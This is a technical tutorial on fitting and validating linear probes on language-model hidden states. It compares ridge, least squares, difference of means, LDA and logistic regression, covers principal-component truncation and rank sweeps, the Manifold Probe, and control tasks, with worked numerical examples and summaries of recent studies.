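An irrelevant component has a true covariance of zero with the target, but its covariance in a sample of n examples is typically about $\sigma_z\sigma_y/\sqrt n$. Least squares divides this by $\sigma_z^2$, which leaves a typical weight of $\sigma_y/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, so irrelevant components with lower variance tend to get larger weights. Ridge regression prevents this because its divisor can't fall below λ/n.

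The table uses n = 8,000, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and λ = 10,000, so λ/n = 1.25. The weights it gives for the irrelevant components are typical sizes.

| Component | Standard deviation | Correlation with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, irrelevant | 0.01 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| Loud, irrelevant | 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Loud, relevant | 3 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
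| Quiet, relevant | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the chance covariance is 0.01/√8,000 = 0.00011. Dividing it by the variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of 1.1, and dividing it by 1.2501 gives 0.0001. In the third row, the covariance is 0.7 × 3 × 1 = 2.1, and the weights are 2.1/9 and 2.1/10.25. Least squares therefore gives the irrelevant quiet component nearly five times the weight of the relevant loud one.

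The figure of 1.1 assumes that the whole target is noise. If the other components explain 86 per cent of the target's variance, only the remaining 14 per cent can produce chance covariances in a joint fit, and the typical weight falls to about 0.4, which is still larger than 0.23.

Ridge makes the weights more stable but biases them towards zero. It multiplies every least-squares weight by $\sigma_z^2/(\sigma_z^2+\lambda/n)$, which lowers the loud, relevant weight by 12 per cent and halves the weight of any component with a variance of 1.25. In the last row it removes more than 99 per cent of a real signal, because the shrinkage depends only on a component's variance. Dropping the quiet components entirely would also add stability and bias, but more crudely.

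The inflated weights change the direction much more than the readout, so very different directions can give almost the same predictions. For a readout from the first and third components alone, least squares gives the direction (0.23, 1.1), with the relevant component first. Its cosine similarity with the relevant component is only 0.20. But the quiet component contributes just 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.011 to the spread of the readout, while the relevant one contributes 0.23 × 3 = 0.7. On similar data, this readout has a correlation of 0.9999 with a readout from the relevant component alone.

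### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

A full-sized state has thousands of components, and their small errors add up. Emneby and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and read the birth year from the 4,096-dimensional state at the last token of the name. In a check on held-out people, they fitted probes to 80 per cent of the data. With the birth years rescaled to have a variance of 1, the mean squared errors were:

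| Probe | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Ridge | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Standard theory accounts for the least-squares result. If the best possible linear readout has an error of s², fitting d weights to n examples lowers the training error to about s²(1 − d/n) and raises the held-out error to about s²/(1 − d/n). Here d/n is 4,096/6,400 = 0.64, so a training error of 0.05 implies s² ≈ 0.14 and a held-out error of about 0.39, close to the observed 0.38. Almost two thirds of the held-out error is therefore variance from fitting too many weights.

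Ridge's error hardly rises on new data, so most of the error above 0.14 must be bias. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty for its effect on the model's output rather than for accuracy, so ridge might predict birth years better with a different penalty.

The components behave as the derivation predicts. When the researchers took the components from one half of the data and measured their covariances with birth year on the other half, 3,976 of the 4,096 were within three standard errors of zero. The states' variance was 0.02 along the least-squares direction, compared with 3.8 along the ridge direction. The ridge probe largely ignored the component with the highest variance, about 25,600, so it does not simply favour high-variance components.

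### How stable the direction is across samples

Split-half agreement measures a direction's variance directly. The researcher divides the examples into two halves, fits a direction to each, and takes the cosine similarity between the two directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test a direction for whether a short message sounded pleased or annoyed. Each half had about 30 pairs of messages, and the two halves covered different topics.

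Agreement was 0.86 for difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression weights on English messages, using the final-token states of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model. Difference of means was more stable in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the state. The comparison somewhat favoured difference of means, because the researchers had chosen layers where mean differences agreed well and hadn't tuned the logistic penalty.

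A classifier can work even when its direction is poorly determined. In Yoruba, the same model's mean differences had an agreement of only 0.10, yet a logistic regression classified 62.5 per cent of new messages correctly. Agreement can also be high because the direction tracks a different variable. At one layer of another model, the Yoruba direction had an agreement of 0.94 but was almost identical to the direction for message length.

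How many pairs a stable direction needs depends on the model. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, describes the agreement between two mean differences, each based on n pairs, as

$$\cos(n)=\frac{1}{1+c/n}$$

The constant c can be understood as the total variance of the differences within pairs, divided by the squared length of their true average. Its median across concepts was about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2B, which spreads each concept over many more directions. According to a fitted curve, an agreement of 0.95 would require n = 19c pairs, or about 63 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma-2-2B. In direct tests with 250 pairs split in half, agreement averaged 0.97 across seven other models and was 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B.

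An agreement of 0.76 understates the accuracy of each half's direction, because both directions contain errors. If the errors are independent, each direction has a cosine similarity of about √0.76 = 0.87 with the one that unlimited data would give.

More data from the same source won't remove differences between sources. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared mean differences between true and false answers. The mean differences from two halves of one dataset, with different question categories, agreed at 0.85, but those from different datasets agreed at only 0.12. In a small pilot, a direction fitted on ready-made answers had an AUROC of only 0.48 on answers the model had written itself.

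### When logistic regression beats difference of means

A stable direction is of little use if its readout is inaccurate. Henry compared estimators on 17 concepts in six models, with 400 training examples and states of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. Both sentences of each matched pair went into the same split, so no probe was tested on a near-copy of a training sentence. Average AUROC on held-out examples was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for LDA and 0.965 for difference of means.

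Most of the average gap between logistic regression and difference of means came from a minority of cases. The median gap was only 0.008. In 54 of the 102 combinations of model and concept, difference of means already reached 0.99, and logistic regression added 0.002. In the 22 where difference of means fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. These weak cases were concentrated in four concepts, including deception and threat severity. In most of the weak cases, logistic regression did as well as usual, so the hidden state contained the information but difference of means failed to isolate it.

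Henry also tested another popular estimator, the first principal component of the differences within pairs. It finds the direction in which the differences are largest on average, whether they come from the concept or from random variation between pairs. Overall, it nearly matched difference of means, with an AUROC 0.007 lower at the layers Henry's method selects. In the minority of cases where the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.90, its AUROC was 0.139 lower. This gap did not shrink as the number of training pairs rose from 10 to 200, which suggests that it comes from bias rather than variance.

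### Do nonlinear probes find more?

Researchers often turn to a small neural network when a simple probe disappoints. Lee and colleagues argue that much of the apparent need for complicated probes comes from the difficulty of estimating covariance in thousands of dimensions. They tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets that pair factual answers with false ones:

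| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with penalty | 0.952 |
| Neural network | 0.952 |

LDA with shrinkage closes 73 per cent of the gap between difference of means and penalised logistic regression, and the neural network gives no further improvement. A second comparison, on instruction-tuned models, shows that too weak a penalty on logistic regression can make nonlinearity appear to help. A neural network scored 0.950, while logistic regression scored 0.935 with a common default penalty and 0.957 with a penalty a thousand times stronger.

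Rescaling every component to the same variance before the fit lowered logistic regression's score from 0.952 to 0.790. The formula for w suggests that this happened because the penalty then shrinks all weights by the same factor, whereas without rescaling it suppresses the noisy, low-variance components more than the high-variance ones.

Lee and colleagues also found that removing the mean-difference direction from the states reduced detection to chance. This is weaker evidence than it appears for their view that this direction dominates the signal. The removal gives both classes the same average, so no coordinate covaries with the label, and a linear probe has to fail however many directions the signal originally occupied.

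Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested the covariance explanation by making the estimate very accurate. They trained LDA on up to 1.22 million examples and compared it with a neural network. AUROC on test questions from the same dataset was:

| Model | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all examples | LDA, all examples, tuned shrinkage | Neural network |
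|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

Sample size mattered even at 20,000 examples, which is 6.5 times the dimension of the Llama model. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from such a sample would spread over the range

$$\left(1\pm\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

or from 0.37 to 1.94. LDA would then overweight the directions that look quiet by accident. With 1.22 million examples the range narrows to 0.90 to 1.10, and shrinkage has almost nothing left to correct. The Ledoit–Wolf formula set α below 0.0001. Poor covariance estimates therefore explain part of the neural network's lead in these two models, but most of the lead remains.

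The neural network's remaining lead may come from the choice of target. To stop probes from relying on features such as answer length, Bhandari and colleagues appended "True" or "False" to each answer and had the probe predict whether the appended word was right. Suppose the state stores the answer's correctness in one coordinate and the appended word in another. The word is right at (1, 1) and (0, 0) and wrong at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both classes have the average (0.5, 0.5), so no linear readout separates them, even though each coordinate can be read linearly. A neural network can combine the two coordinates, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be doing this. The linear probes did score above chance, so some information about the target must also be linearly readable from the states.

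The two studies are therefore compatible. Nonlinear probes may do no better than linear ones when the label is yes-or-no and the penalty is well chosen, but they can do much better when the label depends on a combination of features. In that case, no improvement in the covariance estimate will give a linear probe the same information.

### Three directions for one task

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, show that estimators can differ widely in accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and used the hidden state just before the reply to predict which instruction the model would follow. Their 5,000 examples were split evenly between the two outcomes. At each estimator's best layer, accuracy was 81 per cent for difference of means, 92 per cent for logistic regression and 97 per cent for LDA with almost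 no shrinkage. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompt reached 80 per cent, almost the same as difference of means.

The average absolute cosine similarity across layers was 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and difference of means, and 0.02 between LDA and difference of means. The last value is close to what two random directions would give. Quiet components can explain part of this, since they change a direction's angle without changing its readout much. The difference in accuracy means that LDA also removed unrelated variation that difference of means left in. The data mixed 41 kinds of conflict, which probably added a lot of this variation.

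The estimators agree much more closely on simpler contrasts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 between the directions from logistic regression and difference of means in three of four cases involving compassion and honesty. The similarity was 0.80 in the fourth case, where the two classes overlapped more.

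The direction that is most accurate on familiar data may not be the most accurate on other text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic regression and difference of means across writing styles in medical questions. The two methods performed similarly in most styles, but on text written like clinical notes, difference of means was better in all four models, by an average AUROC of 0.07. Bhandari and colleagues tested probes on two new datasets, and the results varied by model. With Qwen2.5-3B, difference of means beat both LDA and logistic regression on both datasets. With Llama-3.2-3B, it was the weakest linear probe on both. With Gemma-2-2B, it was the weakest on one, and on the other neither it nor logistic regression did significantly better than guessing.

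### Choosing an estimator

The choice of fitting method depends on whether the researcher wants predictions or the direction itself, for example to compare layers or change the hidden state later. The sample sizes below are rough guides for hidden states with a few thousand dimensions.

| Labelled examples | For predicting the target | For the direction itself |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 200 | Partial least squares with a few directions, or difference of means | Difference of means, if its halves agree |
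| A few hundred to several times d | Logistic regression or ridge with a tuned penalty | Difference of means, checked against the penalised probe |
| Hundreds of times d | The same, or LDA without shrinkage | Either, since sampling error is small |

Partial least squares builds a few directions, one at a time, from their covariance with the target. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a version with three directions beat logistic regression with up to 200 examples, and logistic regression did better from 500 upward. For a numerical target, ridge regression replaces logistic regression, and each coordinate's covariance with the target replaces the difference of means. Plain least squares is a poor choice unless n is many times d. If the probe has to work on a new kind of text, labelled examples of that text are the best guide for choosing a method.

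For prediction, the best penalty is the one that gives the probe the lowest error on held-out examples. The language model may still not use the direction found with that penalty.

When the penalised probe and the difference of means point in different directions, fitting the probe separately on each half of the data helps to explain why. If the probe's direction changes between halves, much of the disagreement is sampling noise. If the direction is stable and predicts better than the difference of means, the probe is probably cancelling a high-variance direction that overlaps with the target, as LDA did with the topic.

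## Projecting onto dominant components and choosing how many to keep

Least squares predicted birth years poorly for new people mainly because it had to estimate 4,096 weights from 6,400 examples. Truncation reduces the number of weights to r by projecting every state onto the r dominant components and fitting the probe to the resulting r coordinates. Ridge regression shrinks the weights on low-variance components gradually, whereas truncation sets them to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

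### The procedure

1. Split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Subtract the average training state from every state.
3. Compute the principal components of the training states.
4. Project all states onto the first r components and fit the probe to the training projections.
5. Repeat step 4 for a range of sizes, such as r = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and d. This is a rank sweep. Pick the r with the lowest validation error.
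6. At each r, fit the same probe in a random subspace of r dimensions, made by drawing r random vectors and adjusting them to be perpendicular. The gap between the two probes measures what the choice of components adds beyond having fewer weights.
7. Measure the chosen probe once on the test set.

The result is still a linear readout from the full state. If the probe has weight $a_j$ on component $c_j$, its readout direction is

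$$v=\sum_{j=1}^{r}a_j\,c_j$$

which has no weight along the discarded components. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, use this conversion to compare probes from datasets with different principal components.

Computing principal components from the whole dataset before the split can bias validation scores, even though it needs no labels. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that such steps can make the scores too good or too bad, although a well-known textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, permits label-free selection before the split. The paper also reports that 7 of 20 articles in *Science* with cross-validated predictions had preprocessed the full dataset first.

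Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 training and 100 test states are pure noise in 4,096 dimensions. The 199 components computed from all 200 states reproduce every test state exactly, but they capture only about 5 per cent of the variance of a new state. The test states therefore no longer fairly represent the new states the probe will be used on.

### The error formula

For regression, Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, give the expected error beyond that of the best possible linear readout:

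$$\text{extra error}=\underbrace{\frac{s^2\,r}{n}}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2\,\beta_j^2}_{\text{lost signal}}$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in the target, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the states along component $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the true weight on that component. The lost signal is the part of the target's variance that the discarded components would have predicted, and it enters the error as squared bias.

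Take $s^2$ = 1, d = 400 and r = 40, and suppose the 360 discarded components hold a signal of 0.1:

| Examples (n) | Keep 40 components | Keep all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 3,600 | 0.011 + 0.10 = 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 20,000 | 0.002 + 0.10 = 0.102 | 0.02 |

Truncation wins easily with 500 examples and loses with 20,000. The break-even point is 360/0.1 = 3,600 examples.

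The formula measures error for new labels on the same states. On new states, the full probe does even worse when n is close to d. By the approximation used for birth years, the full probe's extra error at n = 500 is 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4.0, while the truncated probe's is about 0.20.

Keeping another component adds $s^2/n$ to the variance and reduces the lost signal by $\sigma_j^2\beta_j^2$. The component is therefore worth keeping if $\sigma_j^2\beta_j^2$ exceeds $s^2/n$, which is 0.002 for n = 500. But PCA ranks components by $\sigma_j^2$ alone, and a component with high variance can have a true weight of zero.

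When the signal does lie in the high-variance components, truncation can do far better than ridge. Suppose one component has variance 10 and true weight 11, 1,000 others have variance 1 and no signal, and $s^2/n = 1$. Keeping only the first component gives an extra error of 1. Ridge's extra error is about 127 even with the best penalty, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the 1,000 irrelevant weights also shrinks the relevant one. Dhillon and colleagues also proved that if truncation drops exactly the components with variance below λ/n, its extra error is at most four times that of ridge with penalty λ.

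### A known direction gains nothing

Truncation helps only because it leaves fewer weights to estimate, so projection cannot help when the researcher already knows the feature direction, as when comparing a state with a graph node's embedding.

Suppose the state is $f\,w+\xi$, where the noise ξ has standard deviation σ along every axis. Taking the inner product with w gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $\lVert w\rVert/\sigma$ for f = 1. After a projection P onto r components, the best ratio is $\lVert Pw\rVert/\sigma$, which cannot exceed $\lVert w\rVert/\sigma$ because a projection never makes a vector longer. With w = (0.8, 0.6) and σ = 0.5, the ratio is 2.0 in the full space and 1.6 after keeping only the first axis. If w lies entirely within the retained components, the ratio stays the same, because the projection removes only noise perpendicular to w, which the inner product already excluded.

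Even with unequal noise, the best linear readout from the full state is at least as good as the best one from the projected state, because every linear readout from the projected state is also a linear readout from the full state.

### When the top component misses the target

Suppose the topic of a text moves the state along the first axis with a standard deviation of 3. A yes-or-no label moves it by +1 or −1 along the second axis, with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. The variances are 9 and 1.04, so the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the total. A probe that keeps only this component has an AUROC of 0.5, while one that keeps only the second has an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

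Statisticians have long disagreed about how often this happens in practice, as Green and Romanov (2024) recount in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey defended dropping low-variance components, arguing that "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean". Ian Jolliffe answered with real datasets in which those components mattered.

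Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained probes to identify which of ten languages a language model's hidden state came from. Following a common rule, they kept enough components to cover 98 per cent of the variance. In many layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3-3B, accuracy fell to chance in the retained subspace but was 96 to 99 per cent in the discarded remainder. At the layers where an earlier method found the most sharing between languages, two components were enough to reach 98 per cent of the variance. That method measured sharing only within the retained components, so the absence of language information there was mistaken for a shared representation.

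A fixed share of the variance is a poor way to choose r, because the number of components needed to reach it differs considerably between models. OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 components to reach 98 per cent of the variance, and XGLM-4.5B needed 1,702. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components cover from 40 to 90 per cent of the variance in six language models.

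The problem arises partly because a few coordinates of a transformer's state often have very large means and variances. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing components, so that these coordinates don't dominate. This rescaling changes which directions are dominant, but it doesn't use labels either, so the discarded components can still contain information about the target.

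### Estimated components

The components contain sampling error. Green and Romanov point out that the true top component can explain the target completely even when the top component computed from a sample explains none of it.

In the simplest version of their model, one direction has variance τ and all the others have variance 1. The top component of a large sample carries information about that direction only if

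$$\tau>1+\sqrt{d/n}$$

With d = 4,096 and n = 500, τ must exceed 3.9. A direction with variance 3 falls below this threshold, so the estimated top component is nearly perpendicular to it. With 20,000 states, the threshold falls to 1.5, and the estimated component's cosine similarity with the same direction is about 0.93.

This n counts all states, labelled or not. If labels are scarce but text is plentiful, the researcher can compute better components from extra unlabelled states, as long as these come from outside the test set.

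Sampling error also makes it harder to choose r. Green and Romanov find that even when all the signal lies in a few true components, it may be best to keep a few estimated components, a fixed fraction of them, or all of them, depending on the noise, the variances and d/n. A rank sweep on validation data can be used without knowing these quantities.

### A rank sweep with wrong labels

The clearest demonstration that truncation helps comes from image models, not language models. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained logistic regression probes on the internal states of three image networks to sort photographs into ten categories. They replaced 40 per cent of the labels on 5,000 training images with wrong ones and tested on correct labels. The wrong labels could affect only the probe's weights, not the components.

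With all 1,280 dimensions of the EfficientNet-B0 network, the probe was 49.0 per cent accurate. With about 60 components it reached 85.0 per cent, close to the 88.8 per cent it achieved when every training label was correct. With correct labels, truncation gave essentially no improvement in any of the three networks.

Random subspaces gave 27.0 points of this 36-point gain, and a little over half of the 13-point gain in the other two networks. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having fewer weights that can fit the wrong labels. The rest comes from the order of the components. The first 40 held at least 98.5 per cent of the measured separation between category averages, although even the first 60 held only 59 to 73 per cent of the variance. This agrees with *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020), which derives a smaller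 bias for principal components than for random projections when there are more dimensions than examples.

The figure of 85.0 per cent uses the best r on the test set, which a researcher would not know in advance. Wang and Zhang also chose r, the penalty or both on 1,000 correctly labelled validation images, leaving 4,000 for training. Test accuracy with 40 per cent wrong training labels was:

| Network | All components, default penalty | Chosen r, default penalty | Chosen r, tuned penalty | All components, tuned penalty |
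|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 50.2 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

Tuning the penalty without truncation worked best every time. The default penalty was too weak for such noisy labels, and truncation made up for most of that. A rank sweep that compares truncated probes only with an untuned full probe will exaggerate the value of truncation. Wang and Zhang recommend using the sweep to diagnose overfitting, not to train the final probe.

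The pattern also depends on the task. With 100 categories instead of ten, ResNet-18 did best with all components when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and the gain from truncation was only 1.7 points when 40 per cent were wrong.

### Rank sweeps in language models

The effect is smaller in language models. Yao and colleagues trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. With difference-of-means probes, the AUROC from 64 components differed from that of the full state by less than one percentage point across models and layers. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports nearly identical results with 100 components and with all of them.

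The rhetorical-question result is specific to difference of means, which already gives low-variance components little influence on the readout. Yao and colleagues also used 64 components for logistic regression, arguing that later components explain too little variance to add much signal. Language identity is a counterexample, so logistic regression on the reduced state needs to be compared separately with logistic regression on the full state.

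*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) varied r from 4 to 64 in Qwen3-1.7B, whose states have 2,048 dimensions. The targets included whether the model would answer a factual question correctly, and whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. For each target, the best accuracy at any layer varied by at most 5 points across these values of r. This makes r = 16 a reasonable default for these data, but 5 points is not negligible, since the correctness probe beat the best question-only predictor by only 2.4 points.

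A probe can also predict well from components that leave out most of a direction that matters for other purposes. Kazei examined a sparse autoencoder latent whose direction makes the model begin its answer with a refusal. The subspace of 16 components contained only a small part of this direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.37. Adding the direction to the probe did not raise its AUROC above 0.944, so leaving it out had not hurt prediction. But a researcher who looked for the direction only among those components would have missed most of it.

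For tree search, a small r loses information. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model find paths through small trees, and decoded each node's depth and its distance from other nodes. Ten components covered about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers, but the probes' predictions correlated substantially better with the true values when the probes used 50. They kept ten for their main experiments because removing the subspace found with 50 changed the model's output less than removing the one found with ten. The best r for prediction may therefore not be the best for an intervention.

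### Choosing directions with the labels

One way to avoid discarding the target is to choose the directions with the labels. For a direction of length 1, let $\sigma_z$ be the standard deviation of the states along it, $\sigma_y$ the standard deviation of the target, and ρ the correlation between the two. Three methods then differ in what they maximise:

| Method | Quantity maximised by the first direction |
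|---|---|
| Principal components | $\sigma_z^2$ |
| Partial least squares | $(\rho\,\sigma_z\,\sigma_y)^2$, the squared covariance |
| Least squares | $\rho^2$ |

Partial least squares chooses directions related to the target but still favours those with high variance. After finding one direction, the method removes the part of the states that this direction accounts for and repeats the search on what remains. For a yes-or-no target, the first direction is the difference between the mean states of the two classes.

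In the example with topic and label, partial least squares picks the label's axis with unlimited data. With 100 examples, the chance difference in topic between the classes typically tilts the first direction to roughly (0.3, 1). The topic then adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.9 to a signal of ±1, and the AUROC is about 0.94. A second direction lets the probe subtract the topic, so partial least squares may need several directions even for a target that occupies only one.

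Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, compared partial-least-squares components with principal components in Llama 2 13B, which has 5,120 dimensions. For each of six numeric properties, such as birth year, population and latitude, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known people or places. They then predicted the model's answer, which was not always correct. Seven partial-least-squares directions predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91, whereas regression on principal components needed many more to do well. R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties, but only 0.43 for elevation. Across the models tested, two to six directions were usually enough to reach 95 per cent of the best R².

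Directions chosen with labels can fit chance patterns, so they need stricter controls than principal components. Heinzerling and Inui repeated the procedure with shuffled labels and with random vectors in place of hidden states, and neither control produced predictive directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies directions for language identity, compares its label-based subspaces with principal components and random subspaces at eight sizes from 1 to 100 dimensions.

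Labels aren't always necessary for finding a useful component. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), the target was the order in which a prompt introduces entities. The first principal component, which is computed without labels, held almost all the information about this order, as did the first partial-least-squares direction, which uses them.

### Targets that occupy several directions

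Some targets can't be read well as a single number, whichever directions the researcher chooses. Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, so that December is next to January. Even with no noise, the best linear readout of the month's number, from 1 to 12, has an R² of only 0.63, because the number jumps from 12 to 1 while the state moves only one step around the circle. A linear readout can recover the cosine and sine of the month's angle perfectly.

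Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced the Manifold Probe to find such functions automatically. A manifold here is the curve or surface that the target traces out in the state as its value changes. The probe assumes that the state is a sum of the target's contribution and everything else:

$$h=\phi(z)+\eta, \qquad \phi(z)=\sum_k f_k(z)\,w_k$$

where z is the target's value, $f_k$ is a function of it, $w_k$ is that function's feature direction, and η is the rest of the state. Fitting has two stages.

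1. **Find what the state can predict.** The probe searches jointly for a function f and a linear readout $v\cdot h+b$ that agree as closely as possible, minimising the average of $(f(z)-v\cdot h-b)^2$. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 and v = 0 would be a perfect but useless solution. The search then repeats, with each new function uncorrelated with the previous ones.
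2. **Find how the state encodes it.** For each function, a regression of the hidden state on $f_k(z)$ gives the feature direction $w_k$.

The first stage therefore produces readout directions, and the second produces feature directions. In the months example, the probe would find multiples of the cosine and sine, or a rotated version of the pair. Penalties on the length of v and the curvature of f limit overfitting, and the whole problem has an exact solution when the penalties are fixed.

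The method also assumes that the target is independent of everything else in the state. The average state of all examples with value z is then φ(z) plus a constant, so a regression can recover φ. If later songs in a dataset are more often hip-hop, the average state changes with genre as well as year, and the probe's estimate of φ will include both changes.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and with 17,381 places in the United States, training on half of each set. For time, the best-predicted function was almost the year itself, so an ordinary year probe had found the most readable part of the representation but not all of it. Modell rotated the top five functions so that each was large for only a short period. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 at layer 16.

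For space, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. After a similar rotation of the top 32 functions, many corresponded to individual states, with high values inside one state and low values elsewhere. A flat map would need only two directions, so the model's representation of location must curve through more than two dimensions.

Modell used steering to test whether these directions affect the output, fitting a three-dimensional curve for time at each layer and taking 200 test works from each decade. For a target year z, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the state at the last token of the work's title, then measured the probability that the model would give a release date within two years of z.

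Steering raised this probability above the unmodified model's. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, dropped sharply after layer 15, and was gone by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the steered model was about as likely as the unmodified one to answer with a year, so steering did not simply disrupt its output. These comparisons support a causal role for the curve, but they don't show that steering along it works better than steering along a single straight year direction.

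Modell estimates that the Manifold Probe may need tens of thousands of examples for large current models, and suggests first reducing the states with principal components when there are fewer. That reduction may again discard the target, or keep only some of the directions of a curved target. A sweep over r should therefore track the test R² of each function separately, because the year itself may remain readable after the functions that separate decades have been lost.

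## Ruling out other explanations of a high probe score

A probe that scores well on new examples is detecting something in the hidden state that predicts the target, but not necessarily the target itself. For example, a probe for whether a model knows an answer could instead be detecting whether the question is easy or mentions a recent year. The table lists common alternative explanations and a control for each.

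| Other explanation | Control | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises labels | Control task with random labels | Random labels give almost the same score |
| The input words and architecture are enough | Same probe on an untrained model | The untrained model gives almost the same score |
| The wording of the prompt gives the target away | Classifier that sees only the text | The text gives almost the same score |
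| Test items resemble training items | Whole topics, templates or questions kept out of training | The score falls sharply |
| The best of many layers was lucky | Choice of layer repeated for shuffled labels | The best layer for shuffled labels scores almost as high |
| The probe reads a related variable | Related variable held fixed, or its directions removed | The signal disappears |

The simplest check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports an average AUROC of 0.488 for such probes, so the procedure probably doesn't give high scores regardless of the labels. However, this check can't rule out that the probe relies on a variable correlated with the target, such as the length or topic of a question, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to those variables too. A probe that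 relied on length would also fall to about 0.5.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech could read a word's grammatical role from the hidden state. It could also recognise the word "walk" and recall that "walk" was usually a verb in the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising words:

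1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels, and subtract its accuracy from its accuracy on the real tags.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test words also occur in the training text. A probe that has memorised the control label of every training word gets those 950 right and might guess 5 of the other 50 correctly, so it scores 95.5 per cent on the control task. If it scores 97 per cent on the real tags, its selectivity is only 1.5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden states encode grammar.

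Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network's lead of 0.1 points over the linear probe could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

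Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is simply to memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its method gets the tag from the language model itself through a learned prompt, and reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. This measure reflects how hard the labels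 are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

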